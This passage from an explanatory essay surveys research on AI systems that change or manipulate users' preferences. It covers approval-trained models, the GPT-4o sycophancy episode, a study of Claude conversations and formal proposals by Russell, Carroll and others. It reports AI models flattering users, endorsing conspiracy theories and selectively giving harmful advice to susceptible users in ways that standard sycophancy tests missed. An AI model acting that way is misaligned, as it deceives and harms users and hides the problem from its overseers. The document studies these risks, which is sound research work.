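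The model could also earn rewards without changing anyone. When only 2 per cent of the simulated users would already reward harmful advice, it learned to recognise them from hints about their character and gave them harmful advice and everyone else ordinary advice. Standard tests for sycophancy (flattery or agreement at the expense of the truth) showed no difference between this model and the original, so a company relying on them could miss the problem.

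These experiments show that training on approval can cause manipulation, which the studies of feeds could not show. They don't show that the manipulation changes anyone's preferences, because the users were language models and the researchers didn't measure what those users wanted before and after. The training also looked only one or two replies ahead. Williams and colleagues tried up to ten, but the training became unstable and didn't produce significantly more harmful behaviour.

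A milder version of the problem reached real users in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days after completing the release. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) says the company had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Some expert testers had felt the new version seemed slightly off, but users in an A/B test liked it, so the company released it.

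OpenAI doesn't report whether the update changed anyone's preferences. Many people already enjoy flattery, so the model may only have been matching existing tastes, as Freitas-Groff would expect. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI says it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should reduce flattery that people soon tire of. But if Russell is right, a system could also raise long-term satisfaction by changing the people who report it.

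### False beliefs and approval in real conversations

The largest study of real chatbot users covered here, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), comes mostly from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. It used language models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025, looking for those that could distort a user's beliefs, lead her to adopt the AI's value judgments in place of her own, or lead her to act against her values. Even the most common severe risk, that of distorted beliefs, appeared in only 0.076 per cent of conversations. Milder risks were much more common in some areas, and about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried at least a moderate risk of some kind.

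The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had happened. In 0.048 per cent of conversations, or about 720, users seemed to have taken on false beliefs, such as conspiracy theories that Claude had endorsed. In 0.018 per cent, or about 270, users had acted in ways that seemed to go against their values, and many of them said they regretted it. One common example was sending a partner or relative a message that Claude had written.

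The researchers found no case in which a user had clearly adopted value judgments that weren't her own, the category closest to a change of preference. But they could detect such a case only if the user said so in the same conversation, and someone whose values had shifted might not notice. They also didn't follow users from one conversation to the next, so they would have missed a gradual change.

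Users' ratings are further evidence about the incentive. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 rated conversations, those with a moderate or severe risk got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. So did conversations in which users had apparently come to believe something false. Conversations in which users had acted against their values got a much lower share, probably because many of those users had come back to complain.

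This is roughly what we would expect from Russell's argument. A change that people don't notice can leave them satisfied, and a system that learns from their ratings would treat it as a success. But the ratings don't show that the false beliefs made people happier with Claude. People who want a theory confirmed may give a thumbs-up when Claude confirms it, and the researchers couldn't see how the same users would have rated a more sceptical reply.

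Sharma and colleagues also checked whether Anthropic's training would reward such behaviour. They tested a preference model, which predicts which replies people will prefer and provides a score for training chatbots. For each of 360 invented prompts, chosen because they tended to draw out harmful replies, they generated 32 replies and used the preference model to pick among them. The chosen replies were about as likely to be harmful as the replies in general. On these prompts, the preference model neither strongly encouraged such behaviour in Claude nor did much to discourage it.

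## Which preferences should count, and which changes are acceptable

A designer who could perfectly measure how a system changes its users still wouldn't know which changes to allow. In *Human Compatible*, Russell tentatively suggests that machines should learn people's meta-preferences, which he deliberately defines as preferences about processes of change, not about particular changes. If Harriet says she wants to want less cake, Russell replies that she already prefers a future with less cake but lacks the ability to act on that preference.

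A person can, however, want an experience without knowing how it will change her preferences. Russell's examples are travelling the world, joining a community that explores many moral traditions, and spending time alone thinking about the meaning of life. He calls these processes preference-neutral because she doesn't expect them to push her preferences in any particular direction, though she does expect to be better off afterwards. Neutrality isn't enough to make a process acceptable, since few people would expect a blow to the head to improve their preferences.

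Russell is more doubtful about nudges, which steer people by changing how a choice is presented, as when an employer enrols staff in a pension unless they opt out. If people still behave differently after the nudge is removed, either their preferences or how they act on them has changed. Each nudge is also based on a particular idea of a better life. He prefers aids that point out the long-term consequences of a decision.

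He is even warier of using machines to make people more altruistic and less sadistic, proud or envious. He finds the idea tempting but says we should proceed "with extreme caution". In the next chapter, he worries that people who leave everything to machines will lose their skills and independence. Yet as a remedy he suggests a cultural movement that would involve "human preference engineering on a global scale", perhaps with help from superintelligent machines. He doesn't mention meta-preferences there, so it is unclear whether people would have a say in how their preferences are changed.

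### Problems with learning meta-preferences

Russell admits that some people may strongly disagree about which processes are neutral. A religious parent might expect a course on many moral traditions to weaken a child's faith, and so see it as a push in one direction.

Whether a process counts as neutral also depends on who predicts its effects. Harriet may have no idea how a trip abroad will change her, but a machine that knows her well might. It could offer her three trips that all seem neutral to her and recommend the one most likely to make her easy to please. To prevent this, designers would have to require that processes be neutral according to the machine's own forecast, and fewer processes will qualify as its forecasts improve.

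A machine built on Russell's principles would also have to learn meta-preferences from behaviour. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *The problem of behaviour and preference manipulation in AI systems*, object that behaviour shapes preferences as well as revealing them. They cite an experiment in which researchers secretly altered the record of people's stated preferences, and participants often changed their views to match it. They conclude that it becomes impossible to tell whether a system is serving its users well or has altered them to suit it. "Impossible" is too strong, because a company can compare users with a randomly chosen group that doesn't get the system. But that comparison measures average effects, so it provides little evidence about whether a particular person has changed.

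The same researchers still think meta-preferences are necessary. In *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, Ashton and Franklin (2022) point out that people welcome some changes in their tastes. One of the two researchers dislikes mushrooms but would like to enjoy them. Russell could reply, as he does about cake, that this person already prefers a life that includes enjoying mushrooms. But a recommender works with tastes, so a user's wish for a different taste is useful information.

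Ashton and Franklin suggest that a recommender should ask for consent before showing something likely to change a user, much as film classifications warn viewers about content. It could also show her the preferences it has inferred, such as a liking for 1970s musicals, so that she can correct them. They expect meta-preferences to be harder to shift than preferences. A fast-food restaurant may change what someone wants for lunch without changing her wish to be healthy. But they concede that a recommender could change a user's meta-preferences first, and then change her preferences with her apparent permission. Asking for consent also requires the system to predict the effect of each item, and people who are asked too often will probably agree without reading.

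### What "current preferences" means

Meta-preferences would limit how a machine may change people, but whether it has an incentive to change them depends on how it scores its plans. Russell contrasts the "current preferences of current humans" with idealised preferences and with the wishes of designers who may be long dead, so the phrase doesn't settle whether "current" means before or after the machine acts. In the earlier worked example, if the machine scores its plans by Harriet's preferences before it acts, trying for A beats persuading her to want B by 3 to 2. If it uses her preferences afterwards, persuading her wins by 8 to 3.

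On a more charitable reading, the machine plans each decision by the preferences Harriet has at that moment, and plans again whenever they change. If a friend convinced her that B was better, the machine would act on her new preference, but it would gain nothing by convincing her itself. Her preferences could still change by accident, and the machine would serve the new ones as faithfully as the old. It would also still have some reason to stop her from changing her mind.

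### Eight ways to score a person who changes

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, including Russell, 2024) compares eight answers to this question. It starts from a Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning, in which a system acts, the state of the world changes and a fixed reward function scores each step. It adds a variable θ for the person's cognitive state, which includes her preferences, beliefs and emotions. An action can change both the world, from *s* to *s*′, and the person, from θ to θ′. Each θ has its own reward function, so the same step can score well under one θ and badly under another.

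Carroll and colleagues call a problem *normatively ambiguous* if no course of action is best by every reward function the person could come to have. The designer then has to choose which evaluation counts. The table applies their eight notions to Harriet. It assumes that the machine has one chance to deliver something, that persuading her takes a separate step, and that without the machine her preferences would stay the same and she would take B.

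| Notion | Preferences that score the outcome | What the machine does | Main flaw |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Initial | Those she starts with | Tries for A | Can hold her to views she would have outgrown |
| Final | Those she ends with | Persuades her, delivers B | Ignores what she wanted before |
| Real-time | Those she has at each step | Persuades her, delivers B | Rewards influence that pays off later |
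| Myopic | Those she has now, for the next step only | Tries for A | Ignores everything after the next step |
| Natural shifts | Those she would have had without the machine | Tries for A | Gives up on helping her improve on them |
| Constrained real-time | Those she has at each step, but the machine may not alter how they develop | Tries for A | Can forbid most kinds of help |
| Privileged | A set the designers pick | Depends on their pick | Someone has to decide which set is right |
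| ParetoUD | All those she could come to have | Leaves her with B | Often allows only inaction |

The initial notion does well here, but Carroll and colleagues give two examples where it fails. In one, an AI can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. If Bob already is one when the AI learns his preferences, then under the initial notion the AI should keep him that way and pull him back if he drifts. The other, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, concerns a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet but who would hate the life once he had it. Under the initial notion, the AI should push him into poetry and keep him there, even though this would change his preferences and he would then rate every step at −10.

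The researchers themselves propose ParetoUD, where "UD" stands for unambiguous desirability. A policy must be at least as good as inaction by every reward function the person could reach. Among the policies that pass this test, the rule excludes any that another beats by one of those reward functions and at least matches by the rest. In Harriet's case, inaction leaves her with B, which is worth 2 to her now and would be worth 8 to the persuaded Harriet. Trying for A is worth 3 to both. Trying for A therefore fails the test because the persuaded Harriet would rather have B, even though she doesn't exist and only the machine could create her. The rule would also let the machine persuade Harriet before she takes B, since neither version of her counts being persuaded as a loss.

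Carroll and colleagues conclude that every notion either permits unwanted influence or is too cautious to be useful. Their examples prove that each notion can fail, but not that it often does, and a company building a language tutor doesn't need a rule that works everywhere. But the problem remains even though the researchers assume throughout that the machine knows exactly what people want and how that will change. The machine's uncertainty about what people want, which is central to Russell's proposal, therefore can't fully solve the problem.

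They also argue that we can't always tell from the mathematics which influence is acceptable. If we replace Bob's conspiracy theories with piano lessons that a child hates at first and comes to love, the same numbers could describe good teaching. They acknowledge that their model can't directly represent a preference about how one's preferences change. Russell's remedy depends on such preferences, so the eight notions don't really test it.

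### Whether a short horizon would help

One popular remedy is to make the machine myopic, so that it has no reason to work toward changing anyone. Carroll and colleagues find that shortening the horizon prevents a system from learning influence that takes more steps than it counts, and makes slow influence less worthwhile. In Bob's case, the first conspiracy video scores −100 and each later one scores 100, so under the real-time notion converting him becomes worthwhile only at the third step. The researchers also prove that, in a simple class of cases where the change is irreversible, a system with a long enough horizon will always be rewarded for influence that leads to a higher average score.

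But a recommender with a short horizon can fail to account for the later harm of its influence. It shows clickbait because clickbait gets a click now, even though users then trust the recommendations less. A recommender with a longer horizon may avoid clickbait, which was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

Harriet's case has a similar problem. If A were a job that took months to get, a myopic machine would give her B, because applying for A would bring no immediate reward. If the machine could persuade her and deliver B in a single step, and she rated the result at the end of it, the machine would score 8 without looking ahead. Chatbot training is a little like this, because people usually judge a reply after reading it, when any flattery or persuasion in it may already have worked.

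### Removing the incentive without fixing the preferences

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, propose a way to let a system look ahead without rewarding it for changing people. They call part of the world *delicate* if it is hard to say what we want for it and easy to do harm by deliberately influencing it. A person's political beliefs might be an example. The system gets credit only for effects of its actions that don't pass through the delicate part.

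Their simplest example is a robot trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 point and the short path earns 10, but someone is standing on the short path, beside a river. An ordinary reward-maximising robot pushes the person into the river. Farquhar and colleagues instead have the robot calculate its reward as if the person would stay put whatever it did, so it takes the long path. If the person falls in for some other reason, the robot takes the short path. Similarly, a machine serving Harriet would score its plans as if her preferences would develop as they do under some default. Persuading her and delivering B would then be worth only 2, but the machine could still respond if she changed her mind for other reasons.

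This deals well with the incentive, but it doesn't prevent side effects. Farquhar and colleagues tested it on the simulated news recommender from the earlier work on hidden incentives. It slowed the drift in readers' interests with little loss of accuracy and added less than 15 per cent to training time. The interests still drifted, as they did even when the recommendations were random. The researchers say the method is safe only if the delicate part is *stable*, meaning that actions not aimed at changing it are unlikely to do harm. If the articles a reader finds most interesting also happen to radicalise her, a recommender designed only to interest her would still radicalise her.

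Someone also has to decide what counts as delicate, which Farquhar and colleagues call a complicated ethical decision. Ashton and Franklin add that causal analysis alone is not enough, because the method can't distinguish welcome changes from unwelcome ones.

### Choosing for a self that will change

Philosophers have studied the same problem in decisions people make for themselves. L. A. Paul argues in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that some experiences, such as becoming a parent, both change what people care about and teach them things they couldn't have known before. A person therefore can't decide just by imagining each outcome and asking how much she would like it. Paul suggests that she can instead ask whether she wants to discover what the new life is like. A machine with records of millions of parents might predict how satisfied Harriet would be with a child, but only Harriet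 can decide whether she wants to make that discovery. At most, the machine could give her its prediction and let her choose.

Richard Pettigrew gives a more mathematical answer in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, arguing that a person should decide by a weighted average of the values of her past, present and future selves. In a later blog post, *Choosing for Changing Selves I*, Pettigrew describes working this out while deciding whether to adopt a child. The self before the adoption might prefer to remain child-free and the self afterwards might not, so Pettigrew treats the person as a group that includes both selves.

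Averaging is attractive because neither self decides alone, but it is risky as a rule for machines. Suppose we give the present Harriet a weight of *w* and the persuaded Harriet the rest. Persuading her and delivering B is worth 2*w* + 8(1 − *w*), or 8 − 6*w*, while trying for A without persuading her is worth 3. The machine should then persuade her unless *w* is more than five-sixths. With equal weights, persuasion is worth 5, compared with 3 for trying for A. Pettigrew's theory is about people deciding for themselves, whereas a machine that can choose which future self counts can create one that prefers what the machine plans to do. The average also requires comparing points of value before and after a change, which is the problem raised earlier. Pettigrew (2021), in *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, writes that philosophers have hardly considered what preference change means for autonomy,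 which is the part of the problem that matters most here.

### Giving up preferences as the target

Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, reject the assumption behind all these proposals. They argue that people's preferences come from their values and reasons, and vary with the situation and the people they are with. So when Harriet's preferences change, they think it is a mistake to ask which set the machine should satisfy. They would have AI systems meet standards suited to their roles, as people expect of a doctor or a teacher. A general-purpose assistant would be held to the ideal of a good assistant, who admits uncertainty, doesn't pretend to know the best answer to a hard choice, and lets people's values grow without manipulating them.

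Tan and colleagues also discuss a version of Russell's worry that arises in ordinary chatbots. An assistant rewarded for carrying out its instructions has an incentive to steer users towards easy ones. *On preference manipulation in reward learning processes*, a forum post, gives the example of a cooking AI that convinces its owner to order toast and never has to cook cake again. Tan and colleagues suggest building an assistant that compares outcomes only when the sequence of instructions is the same. It would prefer good toast to bad toast and good cake to bad cake, but would have no preference between being asked for toast and being asked for cake. They acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to build this at scale.

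One advantage of role-based standards is that people already use them. A good teacher changes what pupils want without first solving the philosophical problem of changing selves. But the standard allows values to change only through "normatively acceptable" processes, so it still needs an account of which processes those are. Tan and colleagues say society will have to agree on one. Their proposed training method also relies on people judging how well the assistant behaves, and an assistant trained this way may learn to influence those judgments.

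Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, partly spell out such an account. They want systems to improve people's well-being within five limits. They also call these limits meta-preferences, although here designers set them and needn't learn them from each user. A system shouldn't set a person's short-term wants against her deeper values, lead her to an outcome she would later regret, change her too much or too fast, or increase her factual errors. The less certain it is about what she wants, the more it should keep her options open.

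The limit on regret wouldn't protect Harriet, because Kanwal and Tran judge regret by the preferences she has at the end, and the persuaded Harriet is glad to have B. If the machine persuaded her using only true but selected facts, the limit on factual errors might not help either. Her protection would then depend mainly on how much the system may change her preferences, compared with how they would have developed otherwise. Kanwal and Tran don't specify how to make that comparison or how much change to allow. The limit would have to be tight, because even a small rise in how much Harriet values B is enough for a machine scored on her later satisfaction to get a higher score by persuading her.
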